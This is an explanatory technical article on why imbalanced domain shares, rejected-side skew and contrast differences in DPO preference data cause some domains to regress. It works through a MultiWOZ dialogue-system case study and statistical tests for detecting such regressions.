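# How uneven domain composition in preference data makes DPO improve some domains and degrade others

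## What does DPO learn from, and in what ways can its data be unbalanced?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one marked better than the other, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. Developers of open models still use it. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the recent models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

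The comparisons usually come from several domains, such as code, mathematics, safety or hotel bookings, and rarely in equal amounts. After DPO, a model's scores can rise in some domains and fall in others. In *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a dialogue system for travel bookings and tied such falls directly to uneven data. Nearly all the other relevant evidence comes from related work on data mixtures, spillover between tasks and multi-task preference training.

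### Example responses, preference pairs and the reference model

Before DPO, a language model normally goes through pretraining on a very large body of text and then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model assigns to each example response. SFT data contain only good answers, so they don't identify any answers to avoid.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an example from the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a public implementation of the method, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and people pick the better one. According to Lambert, a strong model labels most modern DPO data instead.

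DPO also needs a frozen reference model to measure every change against. This is usually a copy of the SFT model made just before DPO begins.

### The loss and its gradient

RLHF fits a separate reward model (a network that scores responses) to the preference pairs, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the second step has an exact solution in theory. The ideal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is a constant, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the ideal model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

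The other ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the prompt-only term, and no separate reward model is necessary. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(y_c) - R(y_r)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad R(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

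Here y_c is the chosen response to a prompt x, and y_r is the rejected one. Given x, the model in training, whose parameters are θ, assigns response y the probability π_θ(y), and the reference model assigns it π_ref(y). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β is positive, and larger values hold the model closer to the reference (Hugging Face's default is 0.1). The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all pairs in the data set.

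R(y) is the implicit reward of a response: β times the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It is positive when the response has become more probable since DPO began. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the margin, m, so the loss on a single pair is just −log σ(m). Its gradient, averaged over pairs, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

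Gradient descent on each pair pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with the push weighted by σ(−m). This weight is close to 1 when the model gets the pair's ranking badly wrong, one half when the margin is zero, and close to 0 when the margin is large.

Take the sky again, with β at 0.1, and suppose that the reference model gives "blue" and "green" a probability of 0.20 each. Before the first step the trained model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. Some steps later "blue" stands at 0.40 and "green" at 0.05. The implicit reward of "blue" is 0.1 × ln 2, about 0.07. That of "green" is 0.1 × ln 0.25, about −0.14. The margin is 0.21 and the weight has slipped only to 0.45. (Log-probabilities add up over the words of a response, so long responses can build much bigger margins. At a margin of 3 the weight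 is down to 0.05.)

The loss depends only on the gap, so it doesn't fix either probability. If "blue" had dropped to 0.10 and "green" to 0.0125, the margin would still have been 0.21, even though the right answer would have become half as likely as before. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls such a fall likelihood displacement.

A preference pair records which response won but not by how much, so the DPO loss makes no initial distinction between a near-tie and a pair in which one response is far worse. Lambert's statement in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO treats every pair with equal weight concerns these labels. It is therefore consistent with the gradient, where the weights of pairs come to differ only through the model's own margins.

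### How domains enter the loss

The DPO loss is a sum over preference pairs and has no term for domain, so a domain affects it through the number of pairs it supplies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) groups identical comparisons together, which makes the loss a sum over distinct comparisons, each multiplied by the number of times it occurs. Pairs can be grouped by domain in the same way. If a data set has 1,000 pairs about code and 100 about safety, all margins are zero at the start of training and every pair has weight 0.5, so code begins with a total weight of 500 and safety with 50.

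The ten-to-one ratio may not last. If the code pairs reach an average margin of around 3 while the safety pairs are still at 0.2, the coefficients total roughly 47 for code and 45 for safety. How far the parameters move for each domain also depends on the gradients that these coefficients multiply, and on whether the gradients from pairs within a domain point in similar directions.

Gopalan and colleagues show that whether the ratio affects where training ends up, or only how fast it gets there, depends on what the model can represent. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true rewards exactly, then with ample data that setting minimises the loss regardless of the counts. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so they generally can't match all the rewards exactly, and the counts then determine which errors matter most.

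Their worked example has one prompt, three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. Increasing that parameter makes the 2-point response more likely and the 3-point response less likely. If most of the pairs compare the 2-point response with the 1-point one, DPO increases the parameter. The best response then loses probability and the average reward falls below its starting value, even though the preference data accurately reflect the true rewards. The example has no domains, but the same argument can apply to comparisons from different prompts. A domain with many pairs could therefore degrade a domain with few wherever both depend on the same parameters. The example doesn't show how tightly a large language model is constrained in this way.

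Developers can of course change the weights. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, write the general form as

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\,\in\, D_i} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y_c, y_r)$$

where D_i is the set of pairs from domain i, k is the number of domains, 𝓛(θ; x, y_c, y_r) is the DPO loss on one pair and α_i is a positive weight. They name two usual choices. Weighting by pair count sets every α_i to 1, which is ordinary DPO on the pooled data. Weighting equally per domain sets α_i to 1/|D_i|, one over the number of pairs in the domain, so that in the example each safety pair counts ten times as much as a code pair. Drawing training pairs from every domain with equal probability has much the same effect, at the price of repeating the safety pairs ten times as often. (The vocabulary is a trap. Corrado and colleagues call weighting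 by pair count "uniform", and then name the baseline that samples domains equally "Standard Uniform".)

Weighting domains by pair count gives larger data sets more influence, though they may be larger only because their data was cheap to collect. Weighting domains equally ignores difficulty, so an easy domain keeps its full share while a hard one could use more.

### Three things "imbalance" can mean

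Writers on preference data use the word "imbalance" for situations that have little in common beyond the name. Share imbalance is the one described so far, in which some domains supply many more pairs than others. In a made-up data set it might look like this:

| Domain | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reverse a string | Working function | Function with a bug | 1,000 |
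| Safety | Open a neighbour's lock | Refusal | Instructions | 100 |

Side imbalance means that a domain or label turns up much more often among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, or the reverse. In the table above this cannot happen to code as a domain. Every pair has one chosen and one rejected response, both of them are code, and the two sides match however many pairs there are. For the sides to come apart, the two responses to a prompt have to belong to different categories. That happens mainly where the response itself names a category, as in intent classification, the task of working out what a user wants. One component of the system built by Feng and colleagues answers with the name of a tool, such as `find_restaurant`. Invented pairs for a component of that kind:

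| Request | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room for two nights | `find_hotel` | `find_restaurant` | 40 |
| The next train to Cambridge | `find_train` | `find_taxi` | 40 |
| Somewhere cheap to eat | `find_restaurant` | `find_hotel` | 5 |

Here `find_restaurant` appears in 45 of the 85 pairs, 5 times as the chosen response and 40 times as the rejected one, and `find_taxi` appears only as a rejected response. Sorting the pairs by prompt would show five about restaurants and none about taxis, which could lead someone to underestimate how much DPO can affect both domains. The developers want `find_restaurant` to become less likely as a reply to a hotel request, but it is a problem if it also becomes less likely when users ask for a restaurant.

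The remaining kind of imbalance is in contrast, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses that determines what the model learns from a pair. Two domains can have equal numbers of pairs and perfectly matched sides but still differ in contrast. In mathematics the chosen answer may be right and the rejected one wrong, while in casual conversation both may be acceptable and one a little warmer. The contrast may also be an accident of how the data was built. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs in which one fixed model always writes the chosen response and a smaller one always writes the rejected response. Any stylistic habit that the two models don't share then helps predict which response is the chosen one. If a fraction p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones have some feature, a guess based on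 that feature alone is right with probability ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|.

The gap can point in opposite directions in different domains. In this invented case the feature is a bulleted list:

| Domain | Pairs | Chosen responses with bullets | Rejected responses with bullets | Accuracy of guessing from bullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Travel advice | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
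| Both together | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A check on the whole data set misses the problem because bullets are equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Within each domain, however, bullets predict the label four times out of five. Curci and colleagues point out that this cancellation across domains doesn't stop a model from learning shortcuts, because it can tell the domain from the prompt and learn a different shortcut for each.

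They also tested the effect of contrast while keeping each domain's share fixed, by training a small Olmo 2 model on the same prompts with different sets of responses. When the responses came from many models and were ranked by a judge model, the average over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they came from one larger and one smaller model, it fell by 0.1 points, averaged over several such combinations. The runs differed in how the responses were ranked as well as in which models wrote them, so the result does not isolate the effect of style. Giving every domain the same number of pairs would remove an imbalance in share but not this kind of difference.

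*AdaDPO* (2026) uses "gradient imbalance" in another sense, to mean an imbalance between the two responses in a single pair. If the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the gradient with respect to the chosen probability is about a fifth as large as the gradient with respect to the rejected one. This would be true even if the data set's domains were perfectly balanced.

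### Getting worse and gaining less

A domain regression is a drop in a domain's score from before DPO to after it. Suppose a model scores 80 on each of hotels, trains and taxis before DPO, and 88, 81 and 76 respectively afterward. Only taxis have regressed, although trains gained far less than hotels and may well deserve more data. The average rises from 80 to 81.7, so a developer who looked only at the average would consider the model improved and ship it.

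Published work does not always use this definition. Feng and colleagues, for example, say that a domain has degraded when its performance drops below the average accuracy, so a domain could improve and still count as degraded. Comparing two DPO runs also doesn't show whether either one degraded a domain, unless the comparison includes the score before DPO. If the taxi domain scores 80 before DPO, 81 after training on unbalanced pairs and 85 after training on balanced ones, the balanced data worked better, but neither run made the domain worse.

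## What happened when a dialogue system was trained on its own mistakes?

Feng and colleagues found that ordinary DPO made three of five domains worse when they applied it to one part of their dialogue system, and all five worse when they applied it to another. They scored every domain before and after DPO, so these are domain regressions in the strict sense. After they added preference pairs to balance the rejected side of the data, no domain's rate of successful dialogues fell. It is less clear why the added pairs helped.

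### The data and the three agents

The conversations come from MultiWOZ 2.2, a public data set of about 10,400 written dialogues between a traveller and a booking service in Cambridge. Pairs of crowd-workers wrote the dialogues (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020, *MultiWOZ 2.2*). One worker played the traveller and followed instructions about what to find or book. The other played the service, searched a database and recorded what the traveller had asked for so far. Many dialogues cover more than one domain, as when a traveller books a train and then wants a hotel. The test set covers attractions, hotels, restaurants, taxis and trains.

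Some earlier systems had a separate agent for every domain. Feng and colleagues divided the work by step instead and trained three agents, each starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Suppose a traveller who has been asking about restaurants in the centre now writes that any food will do if it is a bit expensive, and asks for a phone number. The intent classification agent receives this message, the name of the last tool and a list of twelve tools, and answers `find_restaurant`. The slot-filling agent then extracts the search terms, known as slots. It has to take "expensive" from the message, carry "centre" over from earlier in the conversation, and note that the traveller wants a phone number. A conventional program looks up the matching restaurants, and the response agent writes the reply. (When 133 trains match a request, the response agent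 should give the number and ask a question that narrows the choice.)

Selecting the wrong tool at the start makes every later step wrong, because the slot-filling agent's instructions depend on the tool. Changing one agent can therefore change the final score in any domain.

Those final scores describe whole dialogues. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) defines Inform as the percentage of dialogues in which the last venue or train the system offers fits the traveller's requirements. Success also requires the system to have provided every detail the traveller asked for, such as a postcode. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human reply. A dialogue counts toward overall Success only if all its domains succeed, which is presumably why the system's overall Success before DPO was 75.4% even though four of the five domains scored higher.

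### How the errors became preference pairs

Feng and colleagues first trained each agent with SFT on the training set. They then collected the agents' errors on the validation set, about 1,000 dialogues not used in SFT, and built preference pairs from them. For the intent agent, the correct tool was the chosen response and the agent's wrong answer was the rejected one. They wanted to use DPO to teach the agents what they had not learned from SFT, especially the complicated rules in the prompts.

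Selecting pairs this way can create a side imbalance between domains. According to Feng and colleagues, most intent errors after SFT were in hotels and trains. Those two domains therefore appeared more often among the chosen responses, while most of the rejected responses belonged to attractions, restaurants and taxis, although nobody had selected pairs by domain.

Feng and colleagues give no counts, so it is hard to tell how unevenly the pairs were spread across domains, but other work on the same dialogues allows a rough estimate. *Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking based on State Graph* (2020) lists 7,371 validation turns (a turn is one exchange between traveller and service) from the preceding release of the data, and 51% of them concern hotels or trains. An agent with the same accuracy in every domain would make about half its errors in those two domains.

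Accuracy seems to have been similar across domains. In a companion paper, *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers fine-tuned the same model to pick intents on the same data set. After SFT, its accuracy was 92.3% for trains, 92.6% for attractions, 93.4% for restaurants, 93.5% for hotels and 95.6% for taxis. At those rates, hotels and trains would account for about 53% of the errors on the test set. The companion paper's model was trained separately, and the dialogue system's agent may have made errors that were more concentrated in those two domains. But if the two were alike, "most" means only slightly more than half, and the whole validation set would have yielded roughly 500 intent errors.

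The rejected side also depends on which wrong tool the intent agent picked. Trains and taxis are probably easy to confuse, since both need a departure point, a destination and a time. In *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019), a model trained without taxi examples still got every taxi slot right in 61% of turns, compared with 76% for a model trained on taxis, because taxi slots take much the same values as train slots. If the agent tended to mistake train requests for taxi requests, taxi tools would appear more often on the rejected side. The agent may also have confused `find_hotel` with `book_hotel`, which would put a hotel tool on both sides of the pair. Feng and colleagues don't break down the errors by which wrong tool the agent picked.

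### Success rates by domain

The researchers applied DPO to the intent agent, then the slot-filling agent, then the response agent. At each stage they compared DPO on the collected errors alone with DPO plus their remedy, Data Distribution Adaptation (DDA), which adds pairs to rebalance the rejected side. Each later stage built on the DDA version of the previous one, so the baseline for the slot-filling columns below is intent DPO with DDA, and the baseline for the response columns is slot-filling DPO with DDA. All figures are Success rates in per cent.

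| Domain | Before DPO | Intent, errors only | Intent, DDA | Slot filling, errors only | Slot filling, DDA | Response, errors only | Response, DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions | 83.2 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Hotels | 74.8 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 73.1 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Restaurants | 85.3 | 79.1 | 85.3 | 73.3 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| Taxis | 85.1 | 73.3 | 86.0 | 79.1 | 88.2 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
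| Trains | 78.1 | 80.0 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 |

Intent DPO on errors alone lowered the score for attractions by 12.2 points, or about 48 of the 396 test dialogues that involve an attraction. Taxis lost 11.8 points (about 23 of 195 dialogues) and restaurants lost 6.2 (about 27 of 437), while hotels gained 0.4 (two dialogues) and trains gained 1.9 (nine). Inform fell from 98.7 to 86.3 for attractions and from 96.2 to 90.2 for restaurants, as one would expect if the agent had begun sending those requests to the wrong tool. Inform for taxis stayed at 100 in every run, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a problem with the test. A likely cause is that MultiWOZ has no taxi database, as Nekvinda and Dušek note, so the system has no entry to get wrong.

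The three domains whose scores fell made up most of the rejected side. This fits the researchers' explanation, but five domains are too few for a demanding test. If exactly three domains were going to fall and each was equally likely to, chance alone would pick these three one time in ten. The pattern also fits an explanation based on the chosen side. Training that repeatedly favours hotel and train tools could lead the agent to choose them too often, which would also hurt its performance on attraction requests. A count of which wrong tools the agent chose after DPO, and for which requests, would help tell the two explanations apart, but the study has only end-to-end scores.

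DPO on errors alone did more widespread damage to the slot-filling agent. Compared with the preceding stage, Success fell by 14.3 points for attractions, 12.0 for restaurants, 6.9 for taxis, 6.5 for trains and 3.6 for hotels. The hotel figure slightly understates the damage, because Inform for hotels fell by 9.8 points. The response agent was hardly affected. No domain lost more than 0.7 points of Success, and BLEU rose in all five.

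All these drops are measured against the previous stage. The paper counts a domain as degraded if it scores below the average, which would be a poor test here. If that means the average over domains, hotels would already count as degraded before DPO began, with a Success rate of 74.8 against an average of 81.3.

### Why slot filling is a different case

Feng and colleagues also plotted the implicit rewards during training. When they trained the slot-filling agent on errors alone, the chosen reward fell below zero, so the correct answers had become less probable (likelihood displacement). The intent agent's chosen reward also fell, but less severely, and the response agent's curves looked fairly normal. Each curve is an average over all domains, so the plots don't show which domains lost the most probability.

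Side imbalance between domains can't easily explain what happened here. The slot-filling agent's prompt already specifies the domain, so both answers in a preference pair for a restaurant request are about restaurants. Feng and colleagues point instead to an imbalance between slots. Many of the errors occurred when the agent had to carry over information from earlier turns, and these errors were very unevenly spread over slots "such as area". But Zang and colleagues list no area slot for trains or taxis, and both domains lost more than six points. Either other slots were badly unbalanced too, or training on some slots damaged the handling of others, or imbalance was not the main cause.

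Similarity between the two answers could also have caused the decline, but it would not explain the recovery. A correct answer might contain an area and a price range, and the rejected answer the same price range with the area missing. The paper's background section cites earlier findings that DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses when they are nearly identical, which could happen even if the errors were spread evenly over slots. Under DDA, however, the slot-filling agent trained on additional wrong answers that were also close copies of the right ones, and its Success rates rose in every domain.

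### Data Distribution Adaptation, step by step

DDA builds on a theoretical result. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Duanyu Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. (Duanyu Feng is not the Zihao Feng of the dialogue study.) Their analysis concerns the two responses in a single pair and leaves experiments to future work. The dialogue researchers extended it to categories, reasoning that if rejected responses are concentrated in one category, DPO will make that whole category less probable. They introduce this step with "we believe", so it is best read as a hypothesis.

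The method has three steps:

1. Compare the categories of the rejected responses with the distribution of categories in the SFT data.
2. Make new wrong answers for the categories that are too rare on the rejected side. For the intent agent, this means replacing the correct tool with a random incorrect one. For the slot-filling agent, it means swapping a slot's value for another value from the conversation, or deleting a value from a slot that has several. For the response agent, it means altering the rules in the prompt so that the model writes an unsuitable reply.
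3. Add these pairs until the rejected side matches the SFT distribution, then run DPO.

For the response agent there is no single correct answer, so a BLEU threshold separates good replies from bad ones.

The target distribution matches the domain shares in the SFT data, which are not equal. Feng and colleagues don't report these shares, but the turn counts in *Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking based on State Graph* suggest that the intent agent's were roughly 28% restaurants, 27% hotels, 22% trains, 15% attractions and 8% taxis. The study tested no other target, such as equal shares, so it offers no evidence that the SFT distribution is the best one.

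Suppose the intent agent made 500 errors, about the number estimated earlier. The next table uses the approximate shares just given, but its counts are invented.

| Domain of rejected tool | Target share | Rejected before DDA | Added by DDA | Rejected after DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions | 15% | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Hotels | 27% | 60 | 210 | 270 |
| Restaurants | 28% | 150 | 130 | 280 |
| Taxis | 8% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
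| Trains | 22% | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Total | 100% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

DDA only adds pairs, so it has to double the size of the data set to reduce attractions and taxis from 46% of the rejected side to 23%.

With DDA, intent DPO lowered Success in no domain and raised it by at most 1.9 points. Trains did better without DDA (80.0 against 78.4), and BLEU for hotels fell from 14.2 to 13.7. Slot filling benefited much more, with Success rising by 2.2 to 6.9 points over the preceding stage. Attractions finished the slot-filling stage at 90.2, compared with 69.4 after DPO on errors alone. DDA made little difference for the response agent because there had been little damage to repair.

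The whole system's Success rate rose from 75.4 before DPO to 76.8 after the intent stage, 81.3 after slot filling and 82.8 after the response stage. Feng and colleagues also report a better combined score than any of the systems they compared theirs with. That ranking deserves some caution, because when Nekvinda and Dušek rescored 13 earlier systems with a single script, some Inform and Success rates were as much as 18 points below the published ones. The comparison between DDA and DPO on errors alone is more reliable, because one group made it using one system.

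### What else could explain the recovery

DDA changed the proportions on the rejected side, and the damage disappeared. It also changed several other things at once.

One is the amount of training. The researchers report two epochs, or passes through the data, so doubling the data set would double the number of examples the model learns from. In the invented case above, the intent agent would train on 2,000 pairs instead of 1,000.

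The new pairs probably changed the chosen side too, because every new wrong answer comes with a right one. A pair that rejects `find_hotel` needs a request for which `find_hotel` is wrong, and the correct tool will usually belong to another domain. Many of the 210 new hotel rejections would therefore have a chosen response from the attraction, restaurant or taxi domains, which had got worse. Those domains may have recovered because their tools made up a smaller share of the rejected side, or because the agent was trained more often to choose them. Feng and colleagues describe a target only for the rejected side and don't report what happened to the chosen one.

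The new pairs also differ in kind from the original ones, which came from cases where the agent disagreed with the data set's labels. Those labels are sometimes wrong. In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) checked the validation and test sets of MultiWOZ 2.1 by hand and changed the recorded slots in 42.6% of validation turns. In one example, a traveller asks for a place to eat in the centre of town, but the label records no area. An agent that correctly answered "centre" would be marked wrong, and DPO would train it to avoid that answer.

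MultiWOZ 2.2 had separately corrected labels in 17.3% of the traveller's messages and may have fixed that one, but many other wrong labels probably remained. One slot-tracking model that Ye and colleagues list was right on 49.7% of turns in version 2.2 and 61.9% in version 2.4. Collecting an agent's apparent errors raises the share of wrong labels, because a good agent's answers differ from wrong labels more often than from right ones. DDA builds its negatives by corrupting answers that the data set records as correct, so it doesn't select for wrong labels and would dilute the ones already there. Part of the improvement in slot filling could therefore come from cleaner data. This is less of a concern for the intent agent, since a wrong price range or a missing area doesn't usually change which tool is correct.

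A size-matched control, which adds the same number of artificial pairs but keeps the original, uneven proportions, would separate some of these explanations. If the damage remained, the proportions would be the likely cause, and if it disappeared, the extra pairs would explain the improvement. The researchers could also have removed pairs until the rejected side matched the target, changing the balance without adding data. The paper reports neither experiment.

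The paper also doesn't report β or the learning rate, so readers can't judge whether a higher β or a lower learning rate would have avoided the damage when training on the same errors. Using the validation set for DPO is another drawback, because developers normally hold out that data to choose between training settings and catch regressions before the final test.

Feng and colleagues report no repeated runs, and each score in the table appears to come from one trained system. Chance is unlikely to explain falls of 12 or 14 points, but it could easily explain a gain of two hotel dialogues.

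## How can one tell that a domain has really got worse?

The most direct check is to score the model on the same questions in each domain before and after DPO. A lower score doesn't prove that the domain got worse, because the test questions are only a sample of what users might ask, and the scoring program may reject good answers whose format has changed. Even if the score barely moves, the domain may have got worse by an amount the test was too small to detect.

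### Scores, averages and sampling error

An average can hide large differences between domains. In the first stage of the dialogue study, Feng and colleagues trained the tool-picking agent on its own errors, and average Success, weighted by each domain's number of test dialogues, fell by about 4.6 points to 76.3%. Success fell by 12 points for attractions but rose by 2 points for trains.

How much of each change could be the luck of the draw? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model gets a share p̂ of n questions right, an approximate 95% interval for the change in its score is

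$$(\hat p_{\text{after}} - \hat p_{\text{before}}) \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{before}}(1-\hat p_{\text{before}}) + \hat p_{\text{after}}(1-\hat p_{\text{after}})}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error (SE) of the change. For attractions, the SE is √((0.832 × 0.168 + 0.710 × 0.290)/396), or 2.95 points, which gives an interval of 5.8 points on either side of the observed loss. Feng and colleagues report no intervals, so those below are new calculations from their published percentages and test counts.

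| Domain | Test dialogues | Success before | Success after | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions | 396 | 83.2 | 71.0 | −12.2 | −18.0 to −6.4 |
| Hotels | 394 | 74.8 | 75.2 | +0.4 | −5.6 to +6.4 |
| Restaurants | 437 | 85.3 | 79.1 | −6.2 | −11.3 to −1.1 |
| Taxis | 195 | 85.1 | 73.3 | −11.8 | −19.8 to −3.8 |
| Trains | 495 | 78.1 | 80.0 | +1.9 | −3.2 to +7.0 |

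All three losses are larger than sampling error would readily explain, and neither gain is.

The intervals leave out variation between training runs, which can be large and can't be measured from a single trained system. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small model eight times with DPO plus an SFT term, changing only the random seed, and the drop in score on one task ranged from 17 to 45 points. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) found that two seeds could lead to opposite outcomes on logic questions at the same β.

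Testing one finished model several times on the same questions doesn't fully measure the uncertainty in its score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. Repeated tests reveal only the second kind, so if a model always gave the same answers, its score would appear to have no uncertainty.

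### Which answers changed

The formula above treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of dialogues. In fact both systems faced the same ones, so a better method is to count the questions the model used to get right and now gets wrong (b), and those it used to get wrong and now gets right (c). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, build their test on these two counts. If the model's true accuracy hasn't changed, each changed result is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The p-value is then the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

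$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}$$

Nine losses and one gain give a p-value of 11/1,024, or about 1%.

To test for an improvement instead, swap b and c. Hotels had a net gain of about two dialogues. Even in the best case, with two gains and no losses, chance alone would produce a result this good one time in four, so the hotel result can't be convincing. Trains had a net gain of about nine. Nine gains and no losses would be strong evidence of improvement (a 1 in 512 probability by chance), while 30 gains and 21 losses would be weak evidence (about 13%). Feng and colleagues publish only the percentages, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

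Pairing usually makes the comparison more precise, because two versions of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and results change on 10% of questions, the unpaired standard error is about 2.2 times too large. The three losses in the dialogue study are therefore probably clearer than they appear in the table.

A large number of changed results isn't evidence of harm by itself. When Kübler and colleagues reran one model with the same settings, 1.3% of its results changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of changed results was about five times the median net change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models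 got different questions right.

Counting the tasks that improved and worsened can also help show whether a reported DPO gain might be due to chance. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) reports gains concentrated in the airline and retail domains after training a customer-service agent on 161 preference pairs. Average reward rose on 12 airline tasks and fell on 7, and rose on 28 retail tasks and fell on 18. If DPO had no effect, splits at least this favourable would occur about 18% of the time for airline and 9% for retail.

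Counts of gains and losses can mislead when a model starts near the top of the scale. On Yuan's tool-calling task, the model got only 2 of 160 questions wrong before DPO, so it had almost no room to improve. The eight training runs produced 45 losses and no gains, but the losses fell on 17 questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28 of the losses. Treating all 45 as independent would therefore exaggerate the evidence of a decline.

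### Showing that a domain held steady

The change for hotels is not statistically significant, but its interval includes a loss of five points. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading "not significant" as "no difference" one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can mean that nothing important changed or that the test was too small to detect a change.

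Equivalence testing separates these cases. The developer first picks a margin of tolerance, δ, the smallest change that would matter. (It has nothing to do with the DPO margin.) The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true change is a loss of δ or more, and that it is a gain of δ or more. With Δ̂ for the observed change, and each test at the 5% level, a large sample must satisfy

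$$\frac{\hat\Delta + \delta}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\delta - \hat\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645$$

This is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the change to lie wholly between −δ and +δ.

For hotels, with a tolerance of five points and a standard error of 3.09, the first ratio is 5.4/3.09, or 1.75, which passes. The second is 4.6/3.09, or 1.49, which fails. Hotels are therefore not shown to be equivalent, but only because the data can't rule out a gain of five points or more, which would not be a problem. For a developer worried about regressions, the first test (called a non-inferiority test) is enough, and hotels narrowly pass it. They would fail with a tolerance of three points. Because the choice of tolerance can change the result, developers should fix it before seeing the data, which was not possible in this retrospective example.

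Yuan set the equivalence margin at five points beforehand and required two kinds of interval to fall within it, one reflecting variation between the eight training runs and the other variation between questions. Accuracy on the tool-calling task fell by 3.5 points. The interval across runs, −4.6 to −2.5, was within the margin, but the interval across questions, −5.3 to −2.0, was not. If Yuan had looked only at variation between runs, the task would have counted as equivalent.

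A change can also be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the two languages for four models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all twelve models tested counted as equivalent across the two languages under a tolerance of ten points. That tolerance would be far too wide for most checks on DPO, since a domain could lose eight points and still pass.

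Small domains make these tests hard to pass. Singh estimates the number of questions required as

$$n = p_d\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where p_d is the share of questions whose result changes and δ is a fraction, so that five points is 0.05. If nothing has really changed, this gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing. (For an 80% chance of passing both, 1.282 has to replace 0.842, which raises the number by nearly 40%.) Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions. With 195 taxi dialogues and changed results on 12% of them, about the median in Singh's data, the smallest loss that the first test could reliably rule out is 6.2 points.

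### Several domains and the worst one

Checking more domains makes a false alarm more likely. If none of five domains had really changed and their results were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. With 17 benchmarks, the chance would be 58%.

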